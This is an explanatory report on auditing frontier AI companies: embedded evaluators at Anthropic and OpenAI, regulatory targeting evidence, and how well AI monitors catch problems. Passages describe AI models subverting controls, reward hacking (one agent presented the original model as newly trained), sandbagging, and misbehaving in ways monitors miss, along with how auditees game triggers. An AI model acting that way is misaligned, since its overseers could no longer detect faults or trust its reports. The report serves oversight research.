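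Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests organising the work around the company's own safety claims. Evaluators try to verify or disprove statements such as "our models have not tried to undermine our safeguards". A small team can manage this, and readers can see which claims held up. But because the company writes the claims, it keeps some influence over what evaluators check. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little effect on the company's decisions.

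### Anthropic and Accenture

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They are to observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to staff. They should be able to report incidents and check whether Anthropic is keeping its safety commitments. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work.

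Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. That is an average of $200 million a year from each company, almost fifteen times what METR received in contributions in 2024. Anthropic admits that many details are unsettled, including what evaluators should see, how they should report it and who should pay in the long run. The agreement is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic plans to bring in other evaluators, and Accenture plans to work with other AI developers.

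Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they wrote, frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the evaluator's findings.

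Accenture seems to fail the condition about other business. It and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a December 2025 partnership, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. An Accenture evaluator who found something embarrassing might worry about harming that partnership, even if nobody at Anthropic mentioned it. The letter also rules out payment that depends on the findings. An ordinary fee doesn't depend on them, but a company that can decline to renew a contract has some influence over the next report.

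Even auditors that take no money from AI companies can face doubts about their independence. Anthropic has discussed embedded work with METR, which would use its own funds. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, doubt that METR is independent because it has ties to people who invest in Anthropic or work there. METR says it refuses money from AI companies and their executives. People who understand frontier AI well enough to audit it have often worked, studied or lived with people who build it, so evaluators with no such ties would be hard to find.

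### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a different task.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, from which OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
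| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Its findings, after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Results on released models only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo's team is the only one whose size is public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their controls, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last question matters a great deal for machine reading, because an automated reader loses some of its best evidence if a model can plan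 misbehaviour without leaving a trace in its written reasoning.

Apollo can examine code, training data, logs and intermediate versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI may withhold material for security or technical reasons or to protect its intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable.

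METR will be free to set its own priorities within a single training run. It can sample the model at different stages, the model's attempts at tasks, and the records from OpenAI's monitoring. This should help it find failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour. A second assessment, of the monitoring system, depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope.

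Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses the pilot's terms with unusual candor. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will have six weeks from early December to study a handful of models, including at least one that the public can't use. They can ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing and provides equipment. A longer assessment planned for early 2027 would also examine how test results influence decisions to release a model.

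Goodfire's role looks the least like an audit. It specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and will help OpenAI find and correct unwanted behaviour during training. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this resembles contract work. He also mentions a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal could be a sign of Goodfire's independence, but it is odd for a company to be assessed by a firm it recently tried to buy.

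Even the largest of these teams has to choose which transcripts to read. Apollo's six people, working full time for four months, have about 4,000 hours in total, while reading a single day's transcripts from a platform as busy as Anthropic's would take 5,000. Working inside the company gives auditors a better idea of which transcripts to read and lets them ask a nearby engineer what a strange entry means.

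### Is this what OpenAI promised?

In September, Altman had spoken of "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She added that nobody has access to the company's internal Slack messages (WXPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Those messages would show what staff say to each other when no auditor is present.

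OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company also presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. The Accord calls for an independent assessment of a company's controls, which is less than Altman offered.

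OpenAI has good reasons for some of the limits. AI companies worry that an embedded evaluator might take their secrets to a rival, and OpenAI's rules for the programme include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. But the limits also affect what the assessors can find. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this is one of an auditor's main jobs, and Anthropic listed it among Accenture's tasks. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues that an assessment can't be truly independent when the company has the final say over so much of it.

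OpenAI's terms have become more open in some ways. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its earlier contracts with outside testers. The testers needed written approval before publishing, and the contract terms were confidential. When METR and Redwood researchers tested the monitoring system in summer 2026, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo and Transluce, by contrast, are allowed to describe their terms and explain how redactions affected their conclusions.

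Readers will therefore know more about what an assessor couldn't establish, even when they can't see why. The one large exception is models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can't publish results on these, so a serious problem with one would appear only in the unredacted report for the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public would have to trust the committee to act. Transluce can also take complaints about access or redactions to that committee.

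### Employees who talk to auditors

Much of the value of working inside a company comes from conversations with its staff, and OpenAI controls these fairly tightly. Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. But an engineer who wants to report a problem quietly may not want Apollo to tell her employer before she has explained the problem.

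Apollo also can't easily publish what it learns from conversations. If an employee says that a monitor was switched off for a week in October, Apollo can report this only after confirming it independently or having OpenAI formally attest to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company hold back facts that only its staff can supply.

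OpenAI's dismissal of three employees around the start of October may also have made staff more cautious. The three, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, worked on safety and alignment. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni said he had also worked on the investigation.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang wrote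 that the message to remaining staff was that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

OpenAI says it investigated and confirmed that all three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company told the Wall Street Journal that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and that it had dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns. It has not publicly explained what else the three did. They wrote to the company's safety leadership, urging it to keep working with outside researchers and to protect open discussion between those researchers and OpenAI staff. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

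Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these statements who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and it may have legal reasons for not publishing its evidence. But an employee deciding whether to talk to an assessor doesn't know who is right either, and has seen the main contact for the last investigation lose his job. Korbak was unimpressed by the November agreements. He wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors really got employee-level access, and that OpenAI was quietly backing away from its promise.

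## How well warning signs find real problems

The example of 100,000 sessions used invented figures for recall and false positives, and the case for following warning signs depends on the real figures. Researchers have studied how well targeting works in tax audits and in inspections of factories, workplaces and water polluters. There is much less evidence about AI companies.

### Factories in Gujarat

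Environmental inspectors in the Indian state of Gujarat normally use their own judgement to choose which factories to visit. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the regulator to double the inspection rate for some factories, chosen at random. The experiment ran from 2009 to 2011 and covered 960 factories, according to J-PAL's summary of the same title.

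Duflo and colleagues reported in an early version of the paper that plants in the programme were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution rules. But the regulator did not identify a larger number of extreme polluters (plants with emissions five times the standard), and the plants obeyed the rules only slightly better than before.

The researchers suspected that the extra inspections had gone to the wrong plants. To check, they built a model of how the regulator normally chooses which plants to inspect. In the model, half the plants get less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expects to be dirtiest may get ten. Simulations suggested that an inspection targeted by the regulator reduces pollution three times as much as one assigned at random.

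The threefold difference comes from the simulations, so it is only as reliable as the model. It is striking because Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted. Even that information was apparently much better than none, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

### Workplaces in the United States

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used to list the American workplaces with the highest injury rates each year and send inspectors to them. Many local offices couldn't visit every workplace on their list, so OSHA's software picked some at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used this random selection to compare similar workplaces with and without an inspection. They found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries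 over the next five years, a 9% reduction.

The researchers then used machine learning to predict how many injuries each workplace would have and how many an inspection there would prevent. If OSHA had sent the same number of inspectors to the workplaces where they would prevent the most injuries, it could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as it did. Sending them to the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have worked nearly as well.

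OSHA used a workplace's past injury rate as its warning sign, but that rate was about two years old by the time OSHA drew up its inspection list. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, in The Regulatory Review, explains that a bad record doesn't guarantee that a workplace is still among the most dangerous, or that its managers will respond to an inspection. An AI auditor who returns to last year's worst team could also be relying on an outdated record if the team has since changed its leader and software.

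The estimates are uncertain. Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, points out that the researchers' preplanned analysis found a smaller effect. In that analysis, inspected workplaces had 4% fewer serious injuries over four years, or 0.8 fewer per inspection, which was just short of statistical significance. The higher estimate may differ partly because the researchers tried to correct for later inspections at some of the comparison workplaces. The injury counts also come from employers, and some might report fewer injuries after an inspection to avoid another.

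OSHA has not tried the new methods in the field either. The best evidence that they would work is a check in the online appendix, where Johnson and colleagues developed their predictions on the lists from 2001 to 2006 and applied them to the lists from 2007 to 2010. The benefits were similar to those from predictions that used all ten years.

The study also supports random selection. Every workplace in the lottery was already on a list of suspicious cases, but chance decided which ones were inspected, so the researchers could learn where inspections did the most good. An AI auditor with more flags than it has time to investigate could similarly choose some at random and use the results to improve how it ranks them.

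### Water pollution

Under the Clean Water Act, federal and state authorities regulate more than 300,000 facilities but can inspect fewer than 10% of them a year. Stanford News' *Stanford students deploy machine learning to aid environmental monitoring* (2018) describes how Miyuki Hino, Elinor Benami and Nina Brooks used past inspections to predict which facilities would fail an inspection. Their models gave each facility a risk score based on its location, industry and inspection history. The researchers then calculated how many violations inspectors would find if they used the scores to choose which facilities to inspect.

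With few restrictions on where inspectors could go, the predicted number of violations was up to seven times the current number, but the researchers considered this scenario unrealistic. With limits such as inspection budgets, the predicted number was about double the current one.

Nobody visited the facilities to see whether the predictions were right. The models also learned only from inspected facilities, so their scores are probably least reliable for kinds of facility that inspectors rarely visit. Hino and her colleagues suggest choosing some facilities at random, regardless of score, and updating the model from time to time. The E&E Lab is now working with the Environmental Protection Agency on models to target inspections under the same law.

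### Tax audits with two purposes

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses separate audits to recover unpaid tax and to estimate how much tax goes unpaid in total. For the estimate, it examines about 15,000 randomly chosen returns almost line by line each year. It chooses other returns to audit because their filers seem likely to owe money.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one set of audits could do both. The researchers treated the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014, whose results were already known, as if they were the whole population. Each method could select 600 returns a year from more than 10,000 and received the results a year later. The researchers repeated the test on 20 subsets of the data. The table shows four of the methods.

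| Method | Unpaid tax found | Average error in the estimate | Typical spread of the estimate | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random choice | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predicted amounts, plus some at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

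Always auditing the tax returns with the highest predicted unpaid tax found more than three times as much money as auditing at random. But the resulting estimate of average unpaid tax was off by about 16%, and repeating the exercise wouldn't have corrected it, because the error was systematic. Adding some random audits reduced the error but didn't remove it.

Adaptive bin sampling, the researchers' own method, sorts returns into groups by predicted risk. It draws more often from the riskier groups but picks at random within each group. Since every return has a known chance of selection, the IRS can weight the results as in the earlier estimates from random audits. The method found almost as much money as the others and its estimates had no systematic error, but any single estimate could easily be a quarter too high or too low.

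These were simulations on past returns, so nobody could change what they reported in response. But the simulations suggest that an auditor can follow warning signs and still estimate how common problems are, as long as chance plays some part in every selection.

None of these gains comes close to the 120-fold advantage of the best monitor in the example of 100,000 sessions, partly because problems were common in these studies. In the tax data, 47% of randomly chosen returns were wrong by at least $200, so even perfect targeting could only have roughly doubled the share of audits that found something. Targeting recovered so much more money mainly because it found bigger errors. If only one session in 5,000 contains a problem, perfect targeting could be 5,000 times better than random choice, but a monitor needs a very low false-positive rate to get much of that benefit. Studies of factories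 and tax returns can't show whether monitors at AI companies have a rate that low.

### Many hits, but all of one kind

Counting the problems that a screen finds can also make it look better than it is. Accountants face this difficulty when they look for errors and fraud in a company's ledger, which may contain hundreds of thousands of entries. Software can score each entry by how unusual it looks, and the accountant reads the most unusual ones first until time runs out.

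Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, an October 2026 paper, tested nine such detectors on the ledgers of four real businesses. They planted five types of anomaly:

- an extreme amount
- an extreme payment period
- an account that the business had never used before
- a new "contra account", the account on the other side of the entry
- two familiar accounts that had never appeared together.

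The largest ledger had about 280,000 entries, of which 4,200 contained a planted anomaly. Three of the detectors did almost perfectly by the usual standard, with an average of 98 anomalies among their first 100 entries. But on average, at least 95.8 of those 98 were of one type, new accounts. An accountant who read those 100 entries would have learned almost nothing about the other four types of anomaly.

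Each detector has a built-in definition of an unusual entry. These three detectors learn the regular patterns in a ledger and give a high score to any entry that the patterns can't reproduce. The researchers had given each account its own column in the data, so a new account created a column that matched no pattern, and its entry went to the top of the list. Rare contra accounts didn't get their own columns. The data recorded only how often the business used them, so none of the nine detectors found more than 15% of the new ones in its top 100 entries on any of the four ledgers.

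Gronewald and colleagues therefore propose measures that account for anomaly type. Recall by type is the share of each type's anomalies that the accountant sees within the budget. Type coverage is the number of types that appear at least once. First-hit rank is how far down the list the accountant has to read before a type appears.

Their main measure, fair-share type recall, divides the budget equally among the types and gives no credit for hits beyond a type's share. With 100 reviews and five types, each type's share is 20. If *h<sub>t</sub>* is the number of hits of type *t*, the score is the average over the five types of

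min(*h<sub>t</sub>*, 20) / 20.

A list with 96 hits of one type and two of another scores (1 + 0.1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.22, although 98 of its 100 entries are real anomalies. When a type has fewer anomalies than its share, the other types divide the rest of that share.

On the largest ledger, the three detectors that found the most anomalies had fair-share scores of at most 0.226. Another detector, which looks for entries that differ greatly from even their closest matches, found only 34 anomalies but scored at least 0.284 because those anomalies were of more than one type. On three of the four ledgers, the detector that found the most anomalies did not have the highest fair-share score.

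The researchers also used a public ledger for a fictional company, with 102,429 entries and eight types of anomaly. The detector with the most hits found 215 anomalies of six types in its first 1,000 entries. Another found only 67, but of seven types.

The hardest type to find was a payment that referred to an unrelated transaction. The detector with the most hits ranked none of these payments higher than 4,641st, and even a model trained on correctly labelled examples ranked none in its top 1,000. Each payment looks ordinary until someone compares it with the transaction it refers to. When the researchers made a few simple comparisons of this kind, all 20 payments ranked in the top 1,000. A monitor that reads agents' transcripts one at a time has the same difficulty detecting a plan spread across many of them.

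On the public ledger, feedback from the accountant helped one detector find many more anomalies but only slightly more types of anomaly. After every 25 reviews, the researchers told the detector which entries had been real anomalies, and it ranked the remaining entries again. The number of real anomalies found per 100 reviews rose from 40 to 68, while the average number of types found rose from 2.7 to 3.0. An auditor of AI companies who updates the ranking after each batch of audits could likewise become very good at finding one familiar kind of misbehaviour.

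The recall figures cover only anomalies that the researchers or the public ledger's designers planted. The real ledgers may contain genuine errors that nobody labelled, and flagging one would count as a false alarm. Gronewald also helped create the public ledger, so it isn't a fully independent test.

### What AI companies publish about their monitors

Suppose two AI companies each have 100,000 sessions in a month, and at each company the monitor flags 412 sessions, 12 of which contain a real problem. The monitor misses 8 problems at the first company and 800 at the second, so its recall is 60% at the first and 1.5% at the second. Auditors who open only the flagged sessions will see the same results at both.

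Auditing some unflagged sessions helps, but it takes many audits to learn much. If an auditor opens 300 at random and finds no problems, up to about 1,000 problems could still remain among the rest, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to about 100 would take 3,000 audits, which would cost $15 million at the $5,000 per audit assumed earlier.

Companies therefore test their monitors in other ways. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026) examines what they have disclosed about monitoring done after an agent has acted. At the time, GovAI knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about it. Both write synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing the sort of harmful actions a misaligned model might take, and check whether the monitor flags them.

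Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts. But a flag is only the first step, because later filters can discard the transcript before a person reads it, and the person may then decide that nothing is wrong. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that monitors cover 95% of a company's sessions and flag 90% of the attacks in them, that filters keep 80% of the flagged attacks, and that reviewers recognise 75% of those they read. The share of attacks that the company catches is then

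0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 ≈ 51%.

A reader who knew only the 90% would think the system was much better than it is.

OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. As GovAI points out, this proves little about the monitor's recall if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour, because the monitor could still miss everything subtle.

GovAI asks companies to publish

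- the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer
- the share of those that the reviewer escalates
- the time between an attack and its detection.

It also recommends making the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, since the second and third figures mean little otherwise. The first figure would help reveal gaps like the one METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI. The delay matters because a monitor that catches every attack a month later won't prevent much harm.

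### When two detectors agree

Auditors can use a standard method to estimate how many problems two independent detectors have both missed. Ecologists use the same method to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch more. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake.

For problems at an AI company, the formula is

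total ≈ (found by the first detector × found by the second) / found by both.

Suppose a monitor finds 40 real problems and employees find 10, including five that the monitor also found. The monitor found half of what the employees found, so its recall is probably about 50%, and the estimated total is 40 × 10 / 5 = 80. Together they found 45 different problems, which leaves about 35 that nobody has found.

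Now suppose the monitor had found all 10 of the employees' problems. The estimate would be 40 × 10 / 10 = 40, the same number the monitor found, so the monitor would seem to have missed nothing.

The formula assumes that problems employees notice are no easier for the monitor to find than any others. Suppose there are 100 problems, 40 obvious and 60 subtle. The monitor finds all the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones, and employees find 10 of the obvious ones. The formula estimates a total of 40 × 10 / 10 = 40 problems, but the monitor has missed 60, so its real recall is 40%. More employee reports of obvious problems wouldn't reveal the mistake. If employees found 20 instead of 10, the estimate would be 40 × 20 / 20, which is also 40.

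Even if the assumption were true, ten matches would be weak evidence. A monitor with a recall of only 74% would have a 5% chance of matching all ten, so the total could reasonably be as high as 54.

The estimate is more useful when the two detectors work in very different ways. For example, a company could check whether its monitor had flagged the incidents that later came to light through victims or journalists, who know nothing about the monitor. Random audits are better still because they aren't biased towards obvious problems, but they find too few rare problems to compare with the monitor's flags.

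### Planting problems to see what gets found

Synthetic attacks are one kind of seeded test case, a known problem that a tester plants. Testers can also use seeded cases to check an automated auditor. Seeding works even for rare problems, since a tester can plant a hundred cases of something that might occur naturally once a year. It can test the whole process if the tester mixes the seeded cases with real sessions and doesn't tell the reviewers which are which.

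The share of planted problems a monitor catches depends heavily on which problems the tester plants. Suppose a monitor catches every obvious problem and a quarter of the subtle ones. If the tester plants 80 obvious problems and 20 subtle ones, the monitor catches 85 out of 100. If real problems are 20% obvious and 80% subtle, it catches only 40% of them. Testers should therefore report results separately for each type, as Gronewald and colleagues do for ledgers, and plant enough cases of each. If a monitor catches all 20 planted cases of one type, the tester can be 95% confident only that it catches more than about 86% of problems of that type.

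Labelled test sets let different people test their monitors on the same cases. METR built one, MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), because it had started using AI monitors on its own evaluations and had no reliable way to check those monitors. MALT contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working as agents on software and research tasks. METR has publicly released about two-thirds of the transcripts.

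METR was mainly interested in reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way the task's designers didn't intend, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than one can. In one transcript of reward hacking, an agent was supposed to make a training program run faster, but presented the original model as the newly trained one.

The set includes 103 examples of reward hacking that occurred without prompting. METR found no natural examples of the more serious kinds of sandbagging, so it instructed models to behave badly and then removed mentions of the instructions from their written reasoning. This produced 1,505 transcripts. Reviewers confirmed that another 1,014 transcripts were harmless. METR presumes a further 8,229 are harmless but estimates that about 6% of those labels are wrong, so it tests monitors only on transcripts people have reviewed.

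At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad transcripts. Access to the agent's written reasoning helped a lot with catching sandbagging but little with catching reward hacking, probably because reward hacking shows up in the code the agent writes.

Even with a recall of 85%, these monitors would raise so many false alarms in the example of 100,000 sessions that an auditor with time for 500 audits would find only 1.7 problems on average. That is 17 times as many as random choice would find, but far fewer than the 12 the auditor would find with the best monitor in that example. METR concludes that these monitors can be useful to someone who has time to check false alarms, and that there is much room for improvement when very few false alarms are acceptable.

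MALT may also make monitors look better than they are. METR found the natural cases of reward hacking by looking for strange scores, searching for keywords such as "cheating" and "hack", and using AI models to classify transcripts. People then checked the results, but the set leaves out any cases that all three methods missed. MALT could therefore have the same weakness as the comparison with employees, because the cases that are easiest to find are the most likely to be in the test. METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious, and that some sandbagging may be impossible to detect from a transcript. It considers a good result on MALT neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting real risks.

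The transcripts are also becoming outdated. All the sandbagging-related ones come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could only handle much shorter tasks than current models can. Today's monitors are probably better than those METR tested, but the agents they monitor are also more capable.

### A test that could settle the question

A frontier AI company could measure how well its warning signs work by combining several of these methods. It would first record what its monitors flagged during one month. Outside testers would plant several types of problems among the real sessions, including subtle cases of each type. Auditors would then examine flagged and unflagged sessions without knowing which were which, so that they didn't look harder at the flagged ones. The unflagged sessions would have to be drawn at random, although the auditors could draw more heavily from those that the monitor had scored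 just below the threshold. The company would publish the results for each type of problem, including how many planted cases the auditors had missed.

For common problems, this would give a clear answer at a reasonable price. If 2% of unflagged code changes contained work that nobody at the company understood, auditing 300 unflagged changes at random would find about six such cases, showing the company that its warning signs were missing a lot. For a problem as rare as a model's serious attempt to escape its restrictions, random audits would probably find nothing, so the estimate of recall would depend almost entirely on how closely the planted cases resembled real attempts.

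## Whether the audited learn to avoid the triggers

A monitor that does well in such a test may do worse a year later, because people at the company will have seen what leads to an audit. Suppose auditors review every code change longer than 500 lines, because long changes contained most of the problems in past records. An engineer who wants to avoid an audit can split a long change into several short ones, and auditors will then no longer find its problems by looking for long changes.

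A trigger becomes less useful as more bad cases move below its threshold. In the example of 100,000 sessions, the best monitor flagged 12 of the 20 bad sessions and about 400 sound ones. If nine of the 12 moved below the threshold, the auditor would still find three problems, 30 times as many as by choosing sessions at random. But the nine would probably include the deliberate breaches, since those are the most likely to be disguised.

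The auditor could also mistake this for progress, since the flagged sessions alone can't show whether the company has fixed its agents.

### Companies, staff and AI systems

A company that shapes its reports to avoid an audit usually does so on purpose. If a score above 50% on a test of dangerous abilities brings closer scrutiny, the company has a reason to prefer a version of the test on which its model scores 48%. As in the inspection game, it weighs the benefit of avoiding scrutiny against the risk of getting caught, so larger penalties or better checks can change its decision.

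Staff may avoid a trigger without meaning to deceive anyone. If a fall in review comments triggers an audit, a manager may ask the team to comment more, and reviewers may respond with remarks about spelling. The number of comments recovers, although nobody is reading the code more carefully. Penalties won't help much when people don't think they have done anything wrong. Auditors would do better to measure something closer to what they care about, such as whether reviewers can explain the code.

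An AI system can adapt to audits without knowing they exist. If the company deducts points for each alert from a monitor during reinforcement learning, a model can avoid the deduction by behaving well or by misbehaving in a way the monitor doesn't recognise. Both earn the same score, so training can reinforce either. Even if alerts never affect the score, developers who train several versions of a model and keep the one with the fewest alerts may be choosing the version whose faults the monitor is worst at detecting.

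OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use didn't seem to make models' written reasoning much less useful to monitors. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but didn't attribute this to training against a monitor.

### Factory auditors in Gujarat

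The evidence is better on how companies and their auditors respond to a known threshold. Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that could cause heavy pollution have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its wastewater and smoke.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants and ran alongside the experiment on factory inspections described earlier. About half of the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

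- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

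Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit. This was well below what the researchers thought a proper audit would cost, so some auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

To check the old reports' accuracy, the researchers had engineers repeat readings at some of these plants too, without warning the auditors. For particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, including 73% that were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

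The cluster of readings just below the limit appeared mainly in the auditors' reports, which suggests that some of those readings were false. Plants that clean up only as much as the law requires could also produce a cluster, but then the engineers would have found it too.

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system reduced this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Auditors still sometimes reported falsely, putting 39% of plants just under the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than the choice of auditors.

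About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary.) Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

Hardly any more readings were within the legal limit than before, and nearly all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues explain this using the regulator's records of punishment. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's electricity made up less than 10% of the regulator's actions when a reading was below 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70% when it was above ten times the limit. The auditors had shaped their reports around the legal limit, but the plants seem to have cut pollution only where it risked serious punishment.

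The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but the researchers hadn't randomised that part. They also warn that the effects might fade over time if the engineers began to collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

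An auditor of an AI company could look for clusters just below the threshold for an audit. If the threshold is a suspicion score of 70 and an unusual number of sessions score 68 or 69, the auditor should open some of them. This wouldn't work for large training runs, because a company has too few to form a pattern. A run reported as just below a legal threshold may really be that size, so the auditor would need to measure the run's computing use independently.

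### Five audit schedules in a simulation

*A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses a computer simulation to compare different audit schedules, which the Gujarat experiment didn't do. Every six months for six years, a simulated company reports a score for how fairly its AI system treats people, on what amounts to a scale from 0 to 100. The auditor compares some of the 12 reports with the true score and objects if the difference is too large to be a sampling error.

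The simulation covers five schedules:

- a single check of the sixth report
- periodic checks of every third report
- random checks of four reports, which the company knows in advance
- periodic checks that also flag any report based on fewer than 500 people
- escalation, which starts with the fifth report and covers every later one if that check finds a difference of more than four points.

The table shows the average number of reports that went out before the one that exposed the company. Runs in which the auditor detected nothing count as 12.

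| Schedule | Constant exaggeration | Flattering estimates | Outdated figures | Small samples | Honest only when checked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single check | 5.0 | 5.7 | 10.1 | never | never |
| Periodic | 2.0 | 2.7 | 6.4 | never | never |
| Random, known in advance | 1.3 | 2.3 | 7.2 | never | never |
| Periodic with minimum sample | 2.0 | 2.7 | 6.4 | 2.0 | never |
| Escalation | 4.0 | 4.4 | 8.7 | never | never |

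Every schedule exposed a company that always exaggerated by five points. Escalation took longer than periodic checks to expose it, but left four false reports unchecked instead of eight. However, it used eight checks instead of four.

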